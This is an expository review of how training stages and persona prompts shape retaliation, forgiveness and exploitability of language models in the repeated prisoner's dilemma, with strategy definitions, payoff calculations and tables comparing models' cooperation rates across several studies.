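# How pretraining, preference fine-tuning and persona prompts change retaliation in language models

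## Retaliation in repeated games and the training stages of a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Researchers can make it play a game by writing the rules into its prompt and asking for a move. When the game runs for many rounds with the same partner, the partner may cheat, and models differ in how they respond. Some cheat back once and then cooperate again, some never cooperate again, and some keep cooperating. Retaliation means treating the partner worse because of the cheating, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation afterwards.

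A model's response to cheating could come from its initial training text, the later training that made it an assistant, or a character it is prompted to play. Distinguishing these sources requires some game theory and a rough understanding of how developers train models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect (that is, to cheat). The usual payoffs are the ones that Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980, with your points first in each cell:

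| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, you score more by defecting, whatever your partner does. If your partner cooperates, defecting earns you 5 points instead of 3, and if your partner defects, it earns you 1 instead of 0. Your partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

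Repeating the game discourages defection only if players retaliate. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting gains you 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses you 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It therefore raises your expected total only if you expect fewer than one further round, which means the chance that the game continues after each round is below one half. If your partner never retaliates, you can defect and take 5 points every round.

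The argument fails when players know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both players should defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people mostly don't play this way in long games, but the reasoning still makes it hard to interpret a model's defection as retaliation when the game's length is announced.

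### Six strategies and their replies to a defection

Game theorists have names for the common strategies in the repeated game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, write each strategy below as a set of replies to the last round's outcome. This format makes it possible to calculate how any two strategies will fare against each other.

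- Always defect defects in every round, so a partner's defection changes nothing.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it answers each defection with one of its own.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it lets a certain share of defections pass and cooperates anyway.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for ever.
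- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0, so it answers a defection by defecting until a round in which both players defect, and then cooperates.
- Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

The strategies differ most clearly when two copies of the same one are cooperating and one copy defects once by mistake. Two grim triggers end up defecting forever, earning 1 point each per round. Two tit-for-tats take turns defecting, which averages 2.5 points, and if mistakes keep happening their long-run average falls to 2.25, no better than if both players chose by coin toss. Two copies of win-stay, lose-shift defect together once, then return to cooperating at 3 points a round.

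Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which players move in turn, and found that two Forgivers recover from a mistake within three rounds. But when both players move at once, as in most experiments with language models, two Forgivers take turns defecting, just like two tit-for-tats, until another mistake breaks the cycle.

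Generosity repairs accidents, but too much of it makes defection profitable. If generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with probability *q* in a long game, a partner who defects in every round earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4*q* on average. That beats the 3 points from cooperation once *q* exceeds one half. A partner who defects only once gains 2 points at first, then loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − *q*, which is profitable overall once *q* exceeds one third. Generous tit-for-tat can therefore forgive with a probability of at most one third without making either kind of defection profitable. This agrees with a formula that Per Molander published in 1985 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, though the encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, which looks like an arithmetic error.

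A strategy can forgive to some extent without being exploitable. A player who always defects scores about 1 point a round against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and about 2.3 against generous tit-for-tat at its most forgiving limit. Against Forgiver, which cooperates every second round, the defector scores 3, the same as it would by cooperating, so any more forgiveness would make Forgiver exploitable.

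### Withdrawal, punishment and spite

The word "retaliation" can cover quite different acts, and an experiment that lumps them together can't say much about where the behaviour came from.

The mildest form of retaliation is withdrawing cooperation, and it is the only form available in the plain prisoner's dilemma. It may not be a sacrifice, because a player who expects their partner to defect again gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is also easy to mistake for retaliation. A player who always defects will defect after a partner's defection, but would have done so after cooperation too. A player is retaliating only if they are more likely to defect after their partner defects than after their partner cooperates.

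In costly punishment, a player pays to make the other player worse off. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, use the word only for this case. They exclude withholding benefits because, they argue, evolutionary theory can explain it without much trouble. In a typical experiment, from *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, participants could spend 1 to 5 cents after each round of a prisoner's dilemma, and each cent they spent took 10 cents from their partner. Punishers did not get their money back, so they could profit only if their partner behaved better later.

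That hope often does not seem to be what motivates people. Raihani and Bshary collect experiments in which people punish in the last round, or punish targets who will never find out. In one experiment, where one player could steal from another, victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer than they were, not just because they had lost money. Raihani and Bshary argue that punishment is often a way of competing, since a small payment can greatly reduce someone else's earnings. A model given a competitive persona might therefore pay to fine others in order to get ahead, even without a grievance.

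Spite is harm to someone who did no wrong, so strictly it isn't retaliation. Biologists usually add that the act must also harm the actor, but Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, dropped that condition and gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers without losing anything themselves. Most participants either did no harm or did as much as the rules allowed. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, similarly distinguish "moral" punishment of defection in the prisoner's dilemma from "antisocial" punishment of cooperation. A test of retaliation in a language model also needs to measure how readily the model punishes cooperators. If it fines them as readily as defectors, the partner's defection did not cause the fines.

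### How training and prompts could shape the reply

In this example, a language model is partway through a repeated game. The prompt contains the payoffs, the labels for the two moves, L (cooperate) and R (defect), and the result of the last round, in which the model chose L and scored 0 points while its partner chose R and scored 5. It ends with a request for the next move. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including R. The percentages below are invented to show how each stage could change the probability of R.

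In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large amount of text, and the result is a base model. The text includes feuds, reconciliations, advice columns, and many explanations of tit-for-tat. Suppose the base model gives R a probability of 70%. This is closer to a forecast than to a decision, because it reflects that the cheated player usually retaliates in texts like the prompt.

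In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good example answers to a set of prompts. Hardly any of the examples need to be about games. If the answers are generally patient and helpful, the model may also play the game somewhat more patiently and helpfully, and R might drop to 50%.

In preference tuning, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, perhaps "R, because they cheated me" and "L, because it may have been a mistake", and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model. Both methods make the preferred kind of answer more probable, usually while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. Raters might prefer the gentle answer, which could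 lower the probability of R to 20%, or they might just as well prefer the answer with the sounder game theory, which would raise it.

A persona prompt adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. For example, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell told GPT-3.5, "You are a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain" (quoted by Pal and colleagues). Putting a line like this before the game might raise R to 95%. A goal instruction ("maximize your own number of points") can have a similar effect, but it gives the model an aim without assigning it a persona.

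### Two claims and what they predict

One claim is that preference training could make a model quicker to resume cooperating after a partner defects, because the people who rate answers plausibly reward courtesy and patience. The model might learn to forgive an occasional slip, which would be useful, but it might also learn to tolerate every defection, which would let a partner cheat it repeatedly.

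Finished models can be harsh or lenient toward a partner that defects. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3. Steady defection was defensible anyway, because the games had a known length of ten rounds. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Fontana and co-workers in which Llama-2 faced a partner that defected 100 times in a row. When Llama-2 could see the full history, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

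Neither result shows which training stage was responsible. To find out, one would compare the same model just before and just after preference tuning. If tuning makes the model more forgiving, the later version should cooperate more often after an isolated defection but still stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting. If tuning makes it more submissive, cooperation should rise in both situations, and a partner should be able to earn more than 3 points a round by defecting. If the two versions respond alike, the finished model's tendency to retaliate comes from SFT or pretraining. The comparison only works when the prompt shows enough past rounds, because a model that sees only the last round can't distinguish an isolated defection from repeated ones.

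The other claim is that a selfish or vengeful persona brings out punitive behaviour that the model learned in pretraining and that later training made rare. The rival explanation is that the model is following an instruction to behave this way.

Instructions affect behaviour strongly enough to make the rival explanation plausible. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to a neutral prompt and put each situation to five models 50 times. Under the neutral prompt, all five always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" added, none ever cooperated in that situation. This wasn't retaliation, because the partner had just cooperated. With "Be a saint", four of the five cooperated every time, even after the partner had cheated them. Since one added sentence can change behaviour this much, a change under a persona is weak evidence that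 the persona revealed an existing tendency.

If the release claim is right, the base model should already punish without a persona, and in a recognisable pattern, such as fining defectors heavily and sparing cooperators. The persona should then bring that pattern back in the post-trained model, including details that are not in the prompt. If the model is only following instructions, its behaviour should instead depend on the prompt's wording, and it should punish even where the base model shows no such tendency. Selfish and vengeful personas should also differ in the last round. A fine can no longer change anything by then, so a model that faithfully plays a selfish character has no reason to spend points on one, while a vengeful character would still do so.

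## How to measure retaliation, forgiveness and exploitability

A player who looks back only one round has what game theorists call a memory-one strategy. Five probabilities fully describe it: the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are memory-one strategies in which every probability is 0 or 1. Researchers can estimate a language model's probabilities by putting it in each of the five situations many times and counting how often it cooperates.

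### Asking for every possible reply

Pal and colleagues did this with five chat models from 2024 and 2025. They give the model the points for each pair of moves and both players' moves from the last round, then ask for one letter, L (cooperate) or R (defect). The prompt doesn't name the game or mention cooperation, since a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might just reproduce strategies from its training data. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also disguises the game, by calling the moves blue and yellow.

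Each query starts a new conversation and describes an invented last round. Researchers can therefore ask about situations that a model would rarely reach by itself, such as GPT-4o having just cheated a cooperative partner. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Closest named strategy |
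|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift (roughly) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat (roughly) |

Retaliation appears as a drop in cooperation from the column where both players cooperated to the one where only the partner defected. The model's own last move is the same in both, so the partner's move must explain any difference. Cooperation drops from 50 to 0 in four models and from 50 to 13 in Llama, so all five retaliate. They differ mostly in what they do after cheating a partner. Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, while Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always cheat again.

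Pal and colleagues also asked the models about a single round with no rounds after it. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini did so 8 times in 50, so these four models cooperate mainly when they expect more rounds. Llama cooperated all 50 times, but L was always the cooperative move and always came first in the prompt, so a preference for the letter L would look like cooperation. Llama chose R often enough elsewhere to rule out a fixed habit of choosing L, but it would be worth swapping the labels in half the queries to check for a weaker preference.

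The counts are also less precise than they look. Llama's 13 L answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 40%. For every model except GPT-5, the researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A model should then give its most likely answer every time. Llama's answers probably varied because L and R were almost equally likely, so tiny numerical differences could change which one it gave. If so, 13 out of 50 may not mean that the model gives L a probability of 26%. Researchers can read the probabilities of L and R directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

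Missing answers can also distort these measures. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined the transcripts of their own benchmark, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A cap on answer length had left some models' replies empty, and the software had silently replaced them with a fixed move. This made their published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid. If the fixed move is cooperation, a missing answer counts as forgiveness.

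### Partners and rivals

Researchers can use the five numbers to work out how the strategy would do against opponents it has never met. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) sorts successful strategies into two classes. A partner strategy always cooperates with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no opponent can average more than 3 points a round against a partner. A rival strategy never finishes with fewer points than its opponent.

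Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are partners if the game is long enough and the reward for cooperating is high enough. Always defect is a rival. Always cooperate is neither, because opponents can exploit it. When a game has a finite expected length, no strategy can be both, because a partner never defects first and a rival never cooperates first.

To check whether a strategy is a partner, Pal and colleagues test it against 32 opponents, the memory-one strategies whose five numbers are each 0 or 1. They rely on a proof that no other opponents need testing. In an endless game, all five models' strategies are partners. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are.

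### What a persistent defector earns

The case that matters most for exploitability is a partner who defects in every round. The model can then only be in one of two positions. Either it cooperated last time and scored 0, or it defected and scored 1. Call its probability of cooperating *a* after scoring 0 and *b* after scoring 1. If it cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds in the long run, then *x* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*, which gives

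*x* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

The model averages 1 − *x* points a round and the defector averages 1 + 4*x*.

For Forgiver, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so it averages 0.5 points per round and the defector averages 3. Llama's measured values are 0.26 and 0.56, so it cooperates in 43% of rounds and averages about 0.57 points to the defector's 2.72.

Llama is the only one of the five models that ever cooperates right after a partner has cheated it, yet a persistent defector gains less from Llama than from Claude. Claude always retaliates, but it cooperates again after a round of mutual defection, so a persistent defector can exploit it every other round.

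In an endless game the defector gains nothing by this, because it averages 3 points a round, the same as it would by cooperating. But its scores run 5, 1, 5 and so on, so it is ahead if the game stops early. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, its expected score rises to 3.01 a round. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, so neither strategy counts as a partner once the game can end.

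Llama's status is uncertain for another reason. It forgives 26% of defections, which is below generous tit-for-tat's limit of one third, but its answers are compatible with a rate as high as 40%.

### Recovering from one mistake

Forgiveness needs a different calculation. Suppose two copies of the same strategy are cooperating and one defects once by accident. The moves that follow depend on both how the other copy responds and what the one that defected does next.

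Two grim trigger players never recover mutual cooperation, while two win-stay, lose-shift players recover it in two rounds. Two Forgivers keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each, because each goes back to cooperating just as the other retaliates.

When a model cooperates only some of the time, its recovery time has to be averaged. If one copy of GPT-5 cheats another, the cheated copy always defects in the next round. The copy that cheated also defects with probability 0.46, and both then cooperate in the following round. With probability 0.54 it cooperates and is cheated in turn, which repeats the situation with the roles swapped. The average wait *T* until both cooperate satisfies *T* = 1 + 0.54*T* + 0.46, so *T* is about 3.2 rounds. The same method gives the waits for the other models.

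| Model | Its average against always defect | The defector's average | Rounds for two copies to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 2.18 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 2.72 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 3 | Never |

Forgiveness and exploitability are separate quantities. Claude and GPT-5 give a defector exactly the same amount, but two GPT-5s recover from a mistake and two Claudes don't. Gemini gives a defector much less than Claude does, yet it still recovers eventually. Playing against a persistent defector tests only how a model responds to being cheated and to mutual defection. Recovery also depends on what the model does after it has cheated the other player, and returning to cooperation immediately, as Claude does, can be badly timed.

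Preference training could make a model more exploitable without making it better at repairing mistakes, so a study has to measure both. Classifying a strategy as a partner doesn't show whether it recovers from mistakes, because Forgiver and grim trigger can both be partners even though neither recovers. Pal and colleagues' payoff calculations assume that players never make mistakes.

Murase and Baek (2020) point out in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that a player trying to be both partner and rival has to forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it has just seen. Whether a model forgives can also depend on the prompt. Akata and colleagues found that mentioning mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 cooperate again, but Pal and colleagues' prompt doesn't mention them.

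### Changing the game's length and payoffs

A sensible player should forgive less when a game is likely to end soon, because there is less future cooperation to win back. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that gave the chance of the game ending after each round, from 1% to 50%.

As expected, GPT-5 cooperated less when the game was more likely to end. After cheating its partner, it cooperated 43 times in 50 when the chance of ending was 1%, but only 9 times when it was 50%. After mutual defection, its cooperation fell from 50 times to 32. Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round, while GPT-4o's response to mutual defection varied with no obvious pattern.

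Claude played Forgiver throughout, which made it exploitable in short games. If each round has a 50% chance of being the last, a partner who always defects can expect about 3.67 points a round against Forgiver, compared with 3 for cooperating.

Llama reacted more to the sentence stating the stopping probability than to the number in it. At every probability, including 1%, it played grim trigger or something very close to it. Without the sentence, it had cooperated 13 times in 50 after being cheated and 49 times in 50 after cheating. With the sentence, both counts were 0. A shorter game seems unlikely to explain this, since a 1% chance of ending means 100 rounds on average, which is not short for a game of "several rounds".

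This makes studies hard to compare. *The Memory Curse* (2026), for instance, tells its players that there is a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run payoff. Judging by Llama, two careful experiments on the same model could find it generous in one and unforgiving in the other because of a single line in the prompt.

Pal and colleagues also varied how much a player gained by defecting. This gain, *x*, was the same whatever the partner did, and they tested every whole number from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and mutual defection earned each *x*. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + *x* and the cooperator got 0.

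Most of the models forgave less as *x* rose. GPT-4o changed abruptly, cooperating after mutual defection 47 times in 50 when *x* was 1 but only 5 times when *x* was 2, which took it from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger. GPT-5 declined more gradually, from 49 at *x* = 1 to 24 at *x* = 9. Claude again stayed with Forgiver through *x* = 9. A partner who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 10 + *x* and *x*, for an average of 5 + *x*. When *x* is above 5, this is more than the 10 points from cooperating, and at *x* = 9 the defector would average 14. Claude had become exploitable without changing its answers, so a model's five numbers measure its exploitability only for a particular set of payoffs.

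Llama responded erratically to being cheated. It then cooperated 43 times out of 50 when *x* was 1, 5 times when *x* was 5, and 47 times when *x* was 10, where mutual cooperation has no higher payoff than mutual defection. If Llama were following a real strategy, I would expect its cooperation to either rise or fall steadily as *x* increased.

### Showing the model one more round

Five numbers can't describe some simple behaviour. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row and so depends on the last two rounds. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which makes 21 situations instead of five.

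Seeing an extra round changed Claude's and Llama's behavior in opposite directions. Claude always cooperated after a round of mutual defection if that was the only round it saw, but never did if it could also see that its partner had cheated it the round before. Based on these answers, a partner that always defected would now get cooperation from Claude every third round instead of every second, and would average 2.33 points per round instead of 3. Two copies of Claude would still never recover from a mistake, and each would average 1.75 points per round afterward, down from 2.5.

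Llama became much more lenient when it had two rounds of history instead of one. It cooperated 38 times out of 50 after the other player defected once following mutual cooperation, but never after two defections in a row. Two copies of Llama would recover from a mistake in about 1.2 rounds. Against a persistent defector, however, Llama would settle into cooperating twice and defecting once, which gives the defector 3.67 points a round. This makes it plainly exploitable, although with one round of history it was a partner, at least on its measured numbers.

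An experiment measures a model's strategy under a particular history limit (the number of past rounds in the prompt), so neither version is the model's "true" strategy. Two training stages are comparable only if the limit is the same for both.

### Cooperation rates and other experimental designs

Many experiments have models play games and report how often they cooperated overall. Pal and colleagues ran some games like this, telling the models that the game would last at least ten rounds and trying all fifteen pairings, including each model with itself. Every player cooperated in every round, so no model had a defection to respond to. GPT-4o and Claude had identical cooperation rates, although one would never forgive a defection and the other would forgive it almost at once. When the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games,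 which was sensible play but not retaliation.

The overall cooperation rate isn't much more informative when players do defect, because it depends heavily on the opponent. Forgiver always cooperates with a cooperative partner, but cooperates only half the time with a persistent defector or, after one mistake, with a copy of itself. A player who tosses a coin every round also cooperates half the time, without responding to anything.

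One remedy is to have every model play against the same simple programs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the opponent then behaves identically for every model. That is true only of programs that ignore what the model does, such as one that always defects. Tit-for-tat applies the same rule to every model, but it copies the model's moves, so two models that play differently soon have different histories to respond to.

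Long games against programs show how a model's behaviour develops, which single questions can't. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition had a small reasoning model play 30-round games against five programs, with the previous ten rounds visible to it. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended its reasoning with the wrong idea of its opponent. As mutual defections piled up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always defect and kept defecting, although cooperating once would have revealed the difference. Its continued defection, which looks like a grudge from the moves alone, came at least partly from this misreading, and its own defections had helped to produce the misleading record.

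Another control is to change the opponent every round, as *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* does in one condition. The model then can't retaliate against a particular player, so if it defects as often as it does when the opponent stays the same, it probably isn't retaliating in either case.

Self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model, is good for finding out what a group of such models would do, but it makes one player's responses hard to isolate. If a later checkpoint cooperates less in self-play, it may be quicker to retaliate, or its partner may be quicker to defect, and a small difference in either can grow over many rounds. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives different checkpoints identical records of past play and compares their next moves.

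Giving each model the same record of earlier moves has much the same strengths and weaknesses as Pal and colleagues' questions, but with longer histories. Any difference in the next move must come from the model. But the record may include moves that the model would never have made, so its response may not be a good guide to how it plays.

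## Testing finished chat models, and why this cannot isolate preference training

Some early experiments seemed to support the claim that preference training makes models forgiving. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma in June 2023. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments.

Brookins and DeBacker tested only GPT-3.5, a finished chat model, and had no base model to compare it with. Their experiment therefore gives no evidence that RLHF caused the model's behavior, although RLHF is an obvious candidate. They also used a one-round game, so they could not test whether GPT-3.5 forgives a defection.

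A chat model may also cooperate for other reasons. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo cooperated more than people did, but also overestimated how much people cooperate. Some of its cooperation may therefore have come from this overestimate, which it could have learned in pretraining. The Next Web (2023) reported that Bauer, a researcher, thought GPT might have picked up human traits from pretraining, data selection or human feedback.

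### Two experiments that disagree about forgiveness

Akata and colleagues first reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did not cooperate again after the other player defected once. The version published in 2025 covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0.

The result held under most changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the moves, added cover stories, lengthened the game and gave payoffs in dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation with the partner that defected once exceeded 10% in only two combinations of labels, order and currency, both of which used coins.

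GPT-4's continued defection looks more like exploitation than revenge, though. Its partner cooperated from round 2 onwards whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 scored 90 points over those nine rounds by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have scored by cooperating. When the prompt revealed the partner's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in every round, including the first, before it had seen any defection. A partner that defected once and then played tit-for-tat would have made a better test, because GPT-4 would then have lost points by continuing to defect.

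GPT-4 wasn't clearly calculating its best move either. It played no differently in the last round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round. When 195 people played against GPT-4, mutual cooperation was slightly more common if the prompt had GPT-4 predict the person's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 without this step the "base" version, but it is still the finished chat model.

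Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, judged Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 more favorably. Each model played 100-round games against partners that chose their moves at random, some cooperating often and others rarely. The researchers repeated each game 100 times. The prompt included the last ten rounds and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run. They also tested the models on the rules and the history, and on most types of question the models answered at least 80% correctly.

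They concluded that the models were at least as cooperative as a typical human player, and that all three tended not to defect first. But the models disagreed about forgiveness:

- Llama 2 almost always defected against partners that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer. Once a partner defected in less than 30% of rounds, its play was closest to always cooperating.
- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile partners, and never quite reached full cooperation even with a partner that never defected.
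- Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds with every partner that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did. Its play was closest to grim trigger.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are chat models from Meta, one generation apart, but they respond to defection in opposite ways. Llama 2's leniency makes it exploitable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects in a fifth of rounds against a player that always cooperates averages 3.4 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. Llama 2 gained nothing from its leniency, because a random partner doesn't reward cooperation.

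The two papers used different models, partners, game lengths and amounts of history, and any of these differences could explain why GPT-4 looked vindictive and Llama 2 looked lenient. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes similarly conflicting results from games where players pay into a shared pot. In one experiment, copies of Claude 2.1 paid in less when a neighbour contributed nothing, while in another, copies of GPT-3.5 paid in more to make up the shortfall.

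### Cooperation in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University tested 25 chat models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation. Four of these were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the other six included games with a shared pot. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and showed the full history of play.

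Across the ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The models differed much less in games that required coordination or reasoning several steps ahead.

Some of the spread in the results comes from differences in the opponents the models faced. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five games for each pairing. The nine more expensive models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs, once each per game.

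This matters for comparisons between models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 39.8% of the time, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's partners cooperated in half of rounds, while Opus 4.6's did so in 72%. After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated as often as Haiku's, and it had responded to cooperation and defection as before, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time. The partners' behavior could therefore account for more than half of the gap, although they were partly reacting to the models.

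The opponents can't explain everything. Among the sixteen models that faced the same field, cooperation still ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

Affonso also found that OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative with each generation, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

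The larger models fit these trends badly. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time and GPT-5.3 only 23.0%, but the rate rose again to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each company had been steadily training its models to be more or less cooperative, its larger models should have moved in the same direction as its smaller ones.

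### Cooperation after a partner defects

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. The table groups the models by Affonso's types and gives the range of these rates within each type.

| Type | Models | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | All six Claude models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63–93% | 1.5–8.8% |
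| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63–84% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Moderate reciprocator | GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with and without reasoning), Ministral 14B | 48–67% | 6.6–24.1% |
| Weak reciprocator | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.3 | 34–35% | 1.8–5.9% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2–13% | 1.0–6.1% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22.2% |

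Immediate forgiveness was rare. Twenty of the 25 models cooperated after fewer than 10% of defections, and none did so after more than about a quarter. Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model overall, cooperated after 4.5% of defections, while Ministral 14B did so after 24.1%, even though its overall cooperation rate was only 37.5%.

These figures are evidence against the idea that finished chat models are generally lenient toward defectors. They don't show whether the models forgive a single defection, because they combine isolated defections with those of programs that defect in every round.

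The type names also imply more than the figures show. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in what they do once the partner cooperates again, and Affonso's figures don't isolate that response. Fontana and colleagues count a return to cooperation at that point as forgiveness, so tit-for-tat is forgiving by their measure and completely unforgiving by Affonso's. Little separates "strict reciprocators" from "grudge-holders" in any case. Affonso sets the boundary at 3% cooperation after a defection, which should make GPT-4.1 a grudge-holder at 1.5%, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

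Llama 3.3 70B behaved most strangely in Affonso's tests, cooperating more after being cheated than after being treated well. Pal and colleagues, using a different prompt, had found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The results may differ because Affonso shuffled the letters that stood for the two moves. The paper's supplement suggests that the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. If the history wasn't relabelled to match, a weaker model could easily have lost track of who had done what.

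### The last round

People who play games of known length still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate, according to the studies that Affonso cites.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
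| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

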